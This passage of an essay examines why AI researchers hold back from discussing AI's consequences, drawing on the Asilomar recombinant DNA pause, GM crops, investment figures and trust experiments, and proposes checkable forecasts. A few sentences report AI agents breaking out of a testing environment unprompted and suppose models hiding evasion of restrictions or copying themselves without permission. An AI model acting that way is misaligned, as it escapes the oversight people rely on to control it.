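None of these studies asked the same researchers what they believed, what they were willing to say and why they held back. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* comes closer. It measured self-censorship on each of ten controversial conclusions, such as the existence of gender bias in science, and asked which research the professors wanted to discourage. More conservative professors reported more self-censorship on all ten conclusions.

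A similar study of AI researchers could first ask them privately how likely they think various good and bad results of success are. It could then randomly assign them different situations and ask how willing they would be to state the same opinion in each. The audience might be a grant committee, a journalist or colleagues. In some situations the employer would have given permission to speak, and in others the researcher would have paid time and a clear method for studying the question. The explanations for researchers' silence predict different answers across these situations.

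| Explanation | What the study should find |
|---|---|
| Sincere disbelief | Low private estimates of danger, and the same opinion for every audience |
| Fear of overpromising | Reluctance to forecast great benefits or great harms, especially to funders and skeptical colleagues |
| Fear of public alarm | Reluctance to discuss harms but not benefits, especially with journalists |
| Lack of time or method | More willingness when somebody provides both |
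| Employer control | More willingness when the employer has given permission |

The study should also ask researchers to guess their colleagues' answers, which would show whether pluralistic ignorance was adding to the silence.

Some people may not admit to being afraid even in a confidential survey, so researchers who study sensitive subjects sometimes use a list experiment. They give half of the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them, not which ones. The other half get the same four plus a fifth, such as "I have avoided discussing a risk because I might seem to be exaggerating what AI can do". If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second group's is 2.2, about 20% of the second group have probably done this, though nobody was asked to say so directly. The method needs many participants, because even with 1,000 people in each group and a typical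 spread of answers, the estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

People may also act differently in a real situation than they say they would in an imaginary one. A better test would follow the same researchers for several years and compare what they say before and after they get tenure, lose a grant or leave a company. If fear of employers is the main cause of their silence, they should speak more freely after leaving, as Hinton did. Leaving should make much less difference if the main cause is fear of hype, because a former employee can still look foolish.

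The hardest problem would be getting the right people to answer. Only 9% of the German scientists who received Marcinkowski and colleagues' invitation completed the survey, and the researchers most afraid of attention may be especially likely to ignore such an email. It would help to describe the study in general terms, as Gates's invitation did, to pay people well, and to make a second, more persistent attempt to reach some of those who ignored the first. If those who answered only after the second attempt were more fearful than the others, the original answers would have underestimated the fear.

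## Does discussing risks cost a field money or trust?

Some researchers may fear a backlash that would never come. Robert Atkinson thought that talk of danger could cut off funding for AI, and many synthetic biologists thought it would turn the public against them. Molecular biologists put such beliefs to a hard test in the 1970s, when they announced that their most exciting new technique might be dangerous and stopped using it for some experiments until they agreed on precautions.

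### The biologists' pause

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she hoped to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumors in hamsters. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to say that the experiment might spread a cancer-causing gene among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but Mertz told him she would not go on with the experiment.

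At a small meeting on research hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale said the cost of precautions would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available", and that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson was less willing to accept the deaths and wanted the National Cancer Institute to pay for safety. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who directed the NIH during the later disputes, describes the exchange. Black expected safety measures to use up research money, but he didn't say that talking about danger would frighten funders away.

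Later that year, researchers showed that they could join DNA from different sources, making what is called recombinant DNA, and get bacteria to copy it. In July 1974, Berg, Watson and others published an open letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy. The letter also called for NIH guidelines and an international meeting (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*). According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause, although the signatories had no power to enforce it.

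About 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met at Asilomar in February 1975. The organizers had asked participants to play down the benefits of the research, which made their warning harder to mistake for a boast. On the second day Watson called for an end to the pause without the strict rules that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist, immediately asked him what had changed in six months. On the third evening the lawyers explained how courts might treat a scientist whose experiment injured someone, and suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over the rules. Fredrickson thought this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. By lunchtime the next day they had voted to resume most of the research with precautions. Only four or five people, including Watson, voted against the final statement.

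The NIH issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. Riskier experiments required weaker bacteria and more secure laboratories, with airlocks and showers at the highest level. For some work, researchers had to use a strain so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

### Cambridge and Congress

*Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that the scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Fear of public alarm, which is supposed to keep researchers quiet, was therefore one of their reasons for acting openly. They hoped to avoid outside restrictions by restricting themselves.

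This worked only partly. Harvard was planning a special laboratory for the research, and in the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two crowded hearings about it. The council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on certain experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), published by an organization of politically radical scientists. But the delay lasted seven months, The Economist's *One city’s concern* reported. A citizens' committee proposed safety rules, and in February 1977 the council adopted them and let the work continue. The city went further than the NIH by requiring safety training for everyone doing the research and representatives of laboratory technicians on the committees that oversaw it.

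The scientists' warning contributed to this dispute. The council used the NIH's categories to define the experiments it prohibited. Without Asilomar, those categories would not have existed, and there would probably have been less need for a special laboratory. But the city also had a long feud with its universities, and the mayor enjoyed threatening to turn Harvard Yard into a parking lot. A local newspaper had published an exposé of the situation at Harvard. Some critics also objected to how the scientists had made their decisions. Members of Science for the People had written in an open letter to the Asilomar conference that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone and that the public had to take part. Involving the public earlier might have prevented some of the anger without hiding any risks.

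Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate recombinant DNA research. Paul Berg told a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science. But Congress passed none of the bills, and the NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978. The precautions probably set the field back two or three years at most.

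### What happened to the money

Federal funding held up. Congress gave the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which paid for much of the country's basic genetics, $187 million for the budget year that began in July 1974, the month of the open letter. The institute got the same amount the next year, which was a cut after inflation, but several other parts of the NIH also had tight budgets that year. Its budget then rose every year and reached $312 million in 1980. Consumer prices rose by about 53% over the same period, so the real increase was about 9%. The budget also covered much research unrelated to recombinant DNA, and it might have grown faster if nobody had raised the alarm.

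The field also attracted private money. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and Herbert Boyer, one of its inventors, helped found Genentech in 1976, the year of the Cambridge moratorium. Yi describes how commercial races then strained the new safety rules. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke them while trying to clone the insulin gene. By the late 1970s, scientists were complaining less about safety and more about the harm regulation and patents were doing to cooperation between laboratories. Commercial conduct caused that loss of trust among colleagues, and would have done so even if no one had warned of an epidemic.

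Some European scientists used the alarm to their advantage. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of scientists that depended on government grants, had reacted nervously to the American pause. One member had heard a colleague voice the suspicion that the Americans were stopping everyone else while they exploited their own early results. But after Asilomar, EMBO's leaders argued that Europe needed a secure laboratory of its own, and European governments approved one in Heidelberg for about 5 million German marks. The laboratory was soon more secure than necessary, and by November 1980 nobody had asked to use it at the highest safety level, though it was crowded with scientists doing less dangerous experiments.

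EMBO's funding was also due for renewal at a time when governments were cutting research budgets. The warning about recombinant DNA gave its scientists something new to offer their funders, which was advice on the subject. EMBO cited this advice as evidence of its value, and in 1978 the governments agreed to extend its support. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO used the controversy to make its case, but this doesn't prove that the governments would have refused otherwise.

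Watson came to regret supporting the pause, and spent years campaigning against laws to regulate the research. In *The DNA Story*, a 1981 collection of documents he published with John Tooze of EMBO, he presented the controversy as a struggle between scientific reason and public hysteria. He had reason to complain, because researchers lost time to rules that turned out to be stricter than necessary. But he and Tooze also wrote that the story had ended in "a worldwide boom industry based on DNA". Watson's experience suggests that a warning will bring unwelcome rules and years of argument, but it is poor evidence that it will ruin a field.

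Berg, who had suffered through the same years, eventually took a kinder view, thinking the scientists' early caution may have contributed to the technology's success. Both men were judging a decision that had defined their public lives, and neither could know what would have happened without it. If a newspaper had discovered the experiments first, the public might have been angrier. It also helped that no accident occurred, since an outbreak traced to a laboratory would have made Watson's complaints about hysteria sound very different.

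### Genetically modified crops

Frightened scientists most often cite the example of Europe's later rejection of GM food. *From "Experiments of Concern" to "Groups of Concern" (2020)* compares how the United States and Britain approached synthetic biology, and finds that Americans kept referring to Asilomar and the British to GM crops. If scientists' frankness about risk had caused the rejection of GM crops, British researchers would have had good reason to keep quiet.

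The chronology suggests that scientists did not create distrust of genetic engineering by discussing its risks. Distrust was strong in parts of Europe before GM food reached the shops. Denmark passed a strict law in 1986. West Germany followed in May 1990, a month after the European Community adopted two directives that regulated organisms according to whether someone had genetically modified them. EMBO had wanted rules based on an organism's properties. Werner Franke, a German cell biologist who spoke for EMBO's government funders, complained that his country's leading parties treated molecular biologists "categorically as irresponsible and immoral scientists". These scientists had been asking for looser rules, not frightening people, and Franke thought they had spoken up too late.

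One could still blame Asilomar for the form of the European laws, because the scientists there had singled out a technique as hazardous and legislators later did the same. But the laws came 15 years later, and most of the scientists' advice in between had been that the danger was smaller than they had first thought.

A food scandal and a company's behavior then made matters much worse. In March 1996, after years of assuring people that beef was safe, the British government admitted that a fatal brain disease in young people had probably come from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering, but it taught people to distrust official assurances about food. That autumn, American soybeans began arriving in Europe with Monsanto's GM beans mixed with ordinary ones, so shoppers could not avoid them. By contrast, a paste made from GM tomatoes had been selling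 well in British supermarkets since February 1996. It was cheaper than ordinary paste and clearly labeled.

One scientist's warning did add to the alarm. In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at a Scottish research institute, said on television that experimental GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society later concluded that his experiments were too flawed to support the claim. The affair probably hardened opinion against GM crops, partly because the suspension looked like an attempt to silence him. But campaigners had already been fighting the soybeans for almost two years when he spoke. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops.

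So candor about risks played at most a small part in Europeans' distrust. They had stronger reasons, since they had been falsely assured that beef was safe and a company had given them no choice about what they ate. Scientists who take the episode as a warning against discussing risks are mistaken.

### AI investment after the warnings

AI investment was already at a record high when Russell and Tegmark answered Atkinson in 2015, and it has grown a great deal since. The warnings also attracted some funding. Elon Musk gave money for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, later added $15 million.

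The warnings of 2023 reached many more people. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was about $25 billion that year, nearly eight times the 2022 total, and about $34 billion in 2024. Private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly in 2023, from about $103 billion to $96 billion, but the decline had started in 2022, before most of the warnings, and investment rose by more than 40% in 2024. AI companies were still raising very large sums in 2026, despite the warnings from their own staff.

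None of this shows that the warnings were harmless. Suppose investment rose from $100 billion to $150 billion, but would have reached $180 billion without the warnings. The statistics would show 50% growth, but not the missing $30 billion. The warnings could equally have increased investment. If it would have reached only $130 billion without them, they added $20 billion, perhaps by persuading investors that a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity must also be able to make money.

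A simpler explanation for the growth is that AI got better and people could see it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and millions of people were using it within days. Nvidia, which makes the chips that AI companies need, first passed $1 trillion in market value on May 30, 2023, the day the center published its statement. The statement is very unlikely to have caused this, because Nvidia had surprised investors with an extraordinary sales forecast the week before. The warning about extinction evidently did not scare investors off, but a smaller effect would be hard to detect alongside such big news.

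Atkinson's prediction still looks wrong, since alarm has grown and funding has continued. It's harder to say whether the warnings affected the grants that university researchers depend on. Private investors decide where most of this money goes, and they want a return. Public agencies answer to politicians, who may react quite differently to talk of catastrophe, so the billions that went to OpenAI are little reassurance to a professor worried about a grant.

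### Experiments on the public

Some critics accept that warnings about extinction haven't hurt the AI industry, but think the warnings have hurt researchers who study AI's present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation. If extinction takes up all the public's concern, these researchers might lose attention and eventually money.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first part of this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to human survival, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing. For consistency, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. They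 then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second, they thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The effect disappeared in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they read, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

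That is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about discrimination. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it can't settle the question of grants, because a foundation with a fixed budget has to take money from one program to give more to another, even if its whole board cares about both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effects on funding and institutional agendas remain an open question, and cites other researchers who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

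Researchers might also worry that they will lose the public's trust if they admit how little they know. Warnings about the distant future are necessarily uncertain, so this worry could keep researchers silent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, on how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In the first, participants read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the estimate. Another also saw a range, for instance that unemployment was between 1,413,000 and 1,555,000. A third read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

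The vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did. On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.5 among people who saw no uncertainty, 4.3 among those who saw the range and 3.5 among those who read the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague sentence, and by less than half a point. In the four experiments combined, giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but had practically no effect on trust in its source.

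Van der Bles and colleagues then tested this on the BBC News website, which in October 2019 randomly showed visitors different versions of an article about unemployment. One version gave the rate as 3.9%, and another added that the true figure was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterward, those who saw the range recognized that the figure was less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people.

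Admitting uncertainty evidently reduces trust less than many scientists expect. However, these experiments were about measured facts. Statisticians can calculate the range for an unemployment figure from the size of their survey, but nobody has a comparable method for the chance that superhuman machines will escape control. A researcher who puts that chance at 1% to 50% has been honest about the uncertainty, but people may wonder whether the range means anything. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguished uncertainty about the present from uncertainty about the future, which people are known to dislike when they make decisions.

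The participants were also judging officials who had nothing to gain or lose from the figures. Neither they nor Hoes and Gilardi's participants judged scientists warning about their own fields. People might trust such scientists more, because the warning seems to go against their interests, or might conclude that the whole field is reckless. An experiment could test this by attributing the same warning to a researcher in the field, an outside critic or a company executive, and asking people how much they trusted the speaker and how much public money the field should get.

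### The cost of an accident

Russell argued that a field that fails to control its risks may lose its benefits too, so people who worry that warnings will harm the field have the problem backward. His example was nuclear power. After the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, Italy abandoned nuclear power and Belgium, Germany, Spain and Switzerland announced plans to do so. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

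Russell was replying partly to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that there was no need to call attention to the risks of AI because advanced societies have a culture of safety. Russell answered that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong. He is surely right, because engineers can't fix a fault that no one mentions.

The accidents did great damage to the nuclear power industry, but they weren't the only reason it stopped growing, so the figures are less conclusive than they look. Reactors take many years to plan and build, so much of the decline after 1991 reflects decisions that utilities had made before Chernobyl. US utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, many of them because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. Some of the political decisions have also been reversed. Germany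 closed its last reactors in 2023, but in 2025 Belgium repealed its plan to abandon nuclear power.

Russell's argument also works only if warnings prevent accidents. If funders and managers ignore a warning, the field may suffer the bad publicity and then the accident too. And even if a field has one serious accident in 50 years, most of its researchers may still have comfortable careers, especially those who retire before it happens.

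For this reason, the nuclear example does little to reassure an individual. In 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric in protest over the safety of nuclear power. One of them, Dale Bridenbaugh, had concluded that the containment structure in one of the company's reactor designs might fail in a severe accident. Reactors of that design melted down at Fukushima 35 years later. The whole industry would have gained if it had dealt fully with such concerns in 1976, but the engineers gave up their jobs to raise them. They became nuclear safety consultants, so their careers survived, though outside the company where they had spent many years.

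## When is restraint justified, and how can consequences be discussed without hype?

A researcher with no worries about career or budget may still avoid discussing remote consequences, because such talk can take attention away from problems that people could deal with now. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, made this case in *If and Then* (2007) against ethicists who were debating immortality and mind-reading machines in the name of nanotechnology. He criticized people who welcomed these futures as much as people who feared them, because both groups had to treat an incredible future as credible before they could argue about it.

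### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Nordmann did not object to honest conditional claims. For example, if people could conquer aging, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he thought this easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. People are then told they have a duty to support a treatment that is still only a possibility.

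Another of his examples comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to machines. The minutes recorded that paralyzed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. At a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate as fast as people speak by 2020. Suppose someone adds that machines will then be able to read people's thoughts, so lawmakers must protect mental privacy now. The slide occurs at the words "will then be able to", where the speaker drops the condition that progress continues and also assumes that fast communication amounts to mind reading.

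The condition also hid a lot of uncertainty. Patients would have reached about 22 letters a minute by 2020 if they had kept gaining the same number of bits each year after 2006, and about 180,000 if their speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years. People speak at roughly 750 letters a minute, so neither calculation gives a normal speaking speed in 2020.

Yet the forecast wasn't foolish. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that turned paralyzed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded some sentences that patients only imagined saying, and tested a mental password to stop the device from decoding private speech by accident. Nordmann was right that the 2006 argument was bad, but mental privacy has become a practical question.

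Nordmann was also unlucky with his example from AI. Nick Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this argument to the way creationists shift the burden of proof. By 2026, hundreds of people at the leading AI companies thought AI might soon automate AI research. Nordmann was good at spotting weak arguments but less reliable at judging which futures were incredible.

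Nordmann advised starting from the present. He approved of the response to global warming because people first made sure the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, without debating the ethics of life under water. He also wanted more attention for existing technologies such as deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression but can also alter a patient's mood.

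### Unlikely but grave

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that avoiding speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She thought people should direct their attention to whatever does the most good, and that an outcome can be terrible enough to deserve preparation even if it is very unlikely.

Suppose one technology has a 50% chance of injuring 1,000 people and another has a 1% chance of injuring a million. The average harm is 500 injuries from the first and 10,000 from the second, so researchers who studied only likely problems would neglect the larger one. But if the true chance of the second disaster is one in 100,000, its average harm falls to 10 injuries, and the first technology's average harm is 50 times as large.

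Roache's conclusion therefore depends on getting the probability roughly right, and the slide from "if" to "then" makes people overestimate it. Nordmann complained that speculation makes remote scenarios look more probable than they are. Roache set this complaint aside, but it seems to deserve more attention. Her calculation also requires an estimate of how much good early attention would do. If nobody can yet do anything about a danger, people may do better to work on a smaller one that they can reduce.

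Speculation can be useful even when the forecast is poor. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out neglected values and let people ask questions that would otherwise go unasked. People can benefit in this way without believing the scenario. Nordmann agreed that philosophers can learn from improbable stories, as long as they don't present them as foresight.

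A recent version of his objection appears in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a post on Cal Newport's blog. The post compares some AI safety discussions to a scientist worrying about how to contain cloned dinosaurs, whose colleagues would immediately ask why anyone expected dinosaurs to return. That question is fair, and someone who can't answer it should hold back the forecast. But answering it takes evidence, and AI researchers now have much more of that than the scientist in the comparison would.

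### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, defined criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use software that supposedly recognizes emotions to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. He accepted the manufacturers' claim that the software works, which could encourage employers to buy it for hiring, where it might reject people for no good reason. Asking first whether the software can recognize emotions at all would protect both the dissidents and the job applicants.

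According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel has also complained that academics who denounce technology's harms often study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. His complaint is similar to Nordmann's worry about wasted attention.

Matt O'Shaughnessy (2023) applied a similar worry to AI policy in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He told leaders to ask whether concern about superintelligence was diverting resources from known problems, justifying costly policies or excluding important voices. He pointed out that AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House covered only models more powerful than any that existed. Sam Altman likewise told Congress that his proposed licenses were "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

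These examples are more troubling than a few alarming headlines, which did not distract the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. A company can make a sincere promise about future models and still use it to avoid obligations for the models it already sells. O'Shaughnessy was also right that debates on national security tend to leave out civil rights groups. His case for doubting superintelligence is less convincing now. He argued in 2023 that people still orchestrated what AI did, but in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment without anyone directing them to.

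### Is the warning a sales pitch?

A stronger charge is that companies profit from the fear. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects several versions of this charge and adds that media companies also benefit from talk of extinction. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings work as advertising, because a technology powerful enough to end the human race sounds more than capable of answering a customer's email.

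This works better as a joke than as advice to customers, who want software that does what they ask. But investors may reason differently, and Michael Serazio's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that the danger was "not a marketing stunt", Serazio answered that a warning can be both alarming and good advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also grants that Coxon was sincere.

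Andrew Ng listed more incentives to warn about AI in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Warnings attract attention, can lead to regulation that burdens competitors, and let a company present itself as the safe choice. Ng had also watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise and become more alarmist, then feel obliged to stay consistent with their public position. This seems plausible, and it could happen to someone with no product to sell. But Ng admitted that any one person's motives are hard to guess, and said that the substance of the arguments should matter most.

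A motive to exaggerate makes a warning weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the warning false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. An independent expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were serious and 20% of the time if it weren't, so the expert's warning should raise the listener's estimate to about 31%. An executive who profits from fear might warn 90% of the time if the danger were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the executive's warning should raise the estimate only to about 14%. If the executive would warn either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if executives are more likely to warn when a danger isn't serious than when it is.

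The listener should therefore look for people with less to gain. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. He also cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, though he risked losing about $2 million in shares. Someone who risks money to give a warning probably believes it. That doesn't make the warning right, and academics can enjoy attention too, but the theory that such warnings are a sales tactic explains these cases poorly.

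Other defenses are weaker. Critics have charged that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers that he donated $10 million two years before they made this charge, but companies often spend more than that on advertising.

People who reassure the public can have motives too. Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Listeners should discount his testimony in the same way, then examine his arguments. Some critics of the industry are also tired of hearing doom talk called advertising. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that this charge "falls woefully short" as a way of understanding what AI is already doing to people.

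### Forecasts that people can check

Restraint is justified when a researcher has no evidence for a forecast or can't state it without making it sound more certain than it is. Keeping quiet about a grave danger is much harder to justify when there is some evidence for it, since the researcher can say how strong that evidence is.

Discussing consequences without hype means keeping the "if" in conditional claims and giving a probability and a date, so that listeners know what "could" means. It also means stating separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be, because people easily let the horror of an outcome affect how likely they think it is. A forecaster should also say what evidence would change the estimate, and record the forecast where others can check it later.

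Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave a date, but "could" might mean 1% or 60%, and "the people building AI" might mean a few colleagues or most of the industry. With invented numbers, a more careful version might read:

> If a company builds AI that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work and can't control it, that AI might kill everyone. I think there is a 50% chance that someone will build such AI by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone, so I put the chance of both at 5%. I would halve the 10% if outside testers spent a year trying to get the best models to evade their restrictions and failed. I would double it if the models learned to hide such evasion from the testers.

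This version is longer and duller than the original, but a 5% chance of everyone dying is alarming without exaggeration. It also lets people disagree about specific numbers. A skeptic who expects such AI to take fifty years can reject the 50% and still accept the 10%.

Reassurances need the same treatment. O'Shaughnessy ended his article by allowing that perhaps "evidence will emerge that superintelligence is more than just science fiction". He didn't say what such evidence would look like, so a reader could not tell when to stop feeling reassured. Using his own reasons and more invented numbers, he could have written in 2023:

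> I think there is a 5% chance that AI will surpass people in virtually every field by 2033. I expect the gains from more data and computing power to run out, and today's systems perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. I would raise my estimate to 25% if AI solved a famous scientific problem by the end of 2026 without a scientist first putting it into a suitable form. The harm could be great enough to justify some research now, but I don't think it justifies licenses that small companies can't afford.

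This version would have given him something to reconsider. By 2026 AI was solving longstanding open problems in mathematics. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported one such solution in July.

Some skeptics have named the evidence they would look for. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* describes checkpoints on any path to extinction by AI that would show when a hypothetical risk was becoming pressing. The proposal to watch organoids for signs of sentience applies the same idea.

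Forecasters can score a prediction by writing its probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 if the event happened, and squaring the result. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. One score isn't enough to judge a forecaster, but about ten of every hundred events that someone rates at 10% should happen. Nobody can usefully score a forecast of extinction, so forecasters need to predict events that would come before it, such as a model copying itself to another computer without permission by a certain date.

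The investor Nathan Benaich has done something like this for years. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) describes making predictions each year and later grading them. He chooses the questions and grades the predictions himself, so an independent judge would be better. There is good evidence that this kind of practice improves short-term forecasts. In tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011 to 2015, the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock found that training in probability and working in teams made people more accurate. Most of the questions were about events within a year or so, and nobody has shown that this skill extends to predicting the effects of superhuman machines decades away.

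Numbers can also become hype. A journalist can report the 5% and leave out the conditions, and researchers can repeat estimates of doom as slogans. But a researcher who wrote the conditions down can at least point to them. Giving a probability may also reduce the penalty for a false alarm, since an event rated at 5% will usually not happen. That helps only if colleagues accept this reasoning, and some will suspect the forecaster of making a claim that can never be proved wrong.

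### Sharing the cost of speaking

A researcher who words a claim carefully is still solely responsible for it. Joint statements spread the risk, and an organizer can reduce it further by promising to publish the names only after, say, a hundred people have signed. AI researchers, company employees and others have repeatedly issued joint statements. Hiscott and colleagues described an open letter calling for action on the economic disruption that AI may soon cause.

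Many signatures on a joint statement show that people will speak together, but not how many would have stayed silent alone. Signatures also don't guarantee results. In March 2023, Musk, Steve Wozniak and others called for a pause in developing more powerful AI, but companies went on to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Joint statements also tend to be vague, because every condition or number gives someone a reason not to sign. The one-sentence statement on extinction that same year gave no probability or date.

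Standing expert reviews have room to discuss consequences in detail. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair an international report on the safety of advanced AI. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), covers emerging risks from general-purpose AI, including misuse and loss of control. More than 100 experts guided it, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. A scientist who helps with such a report is responding to a government's request, so colleagues have less reason to suspect self-promotion.

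The review's report should also explain where and why experts disagree, and it can record dissenting views, according to the UK government's page on the review's procedures, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). This matters because a committee that has to agree may publish only what its most cautious members will accept. The United Nations now has its own review, and its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has produced a *Preliminary Report*.

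These reviews show that governments and experts from many countries are willing to cooperate on the subject. It is harder to find evidence that the reviews change policy or make individual scientists more willing to speak. The 2026 edition makes no specific policy recommendations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said he expected no treaties from the summit that followed but hoped for informal coordination. He also thought AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

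Funders could go further by requiring every applicant to describe what would follow if the project succeeded. Nobody would look boastful or alarmist for answering a compulsory question. NeurIPS got most of its authors to write about broader impacts this way, but only after they had finished the research, whereas a funder can ask while the plans can still change.

An AI grant program at Stanford University required applicants to describe their project's risks to society and respond to a panel's comments before they received any money. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. In 2021 Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, who ran the program, reported that 58% of the researchers they surveyed felt the process had influenced the design of their projects, and that all of those surveyed were willing to take part again.

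This is the most direct evidence that any of these arrangements changes what researchers do. The figures come from people who had just received grants through the program, so they may have judged it generously. The panel most often raised issues such as harm to minority groups and the misuse of results, and a question about risks in general may never lead an applicant to consider superhuman machines. A funder who wants to hear about the consequences of success would have to ask about them directly and assure applicants that they won't lose the grant for answering honestly.
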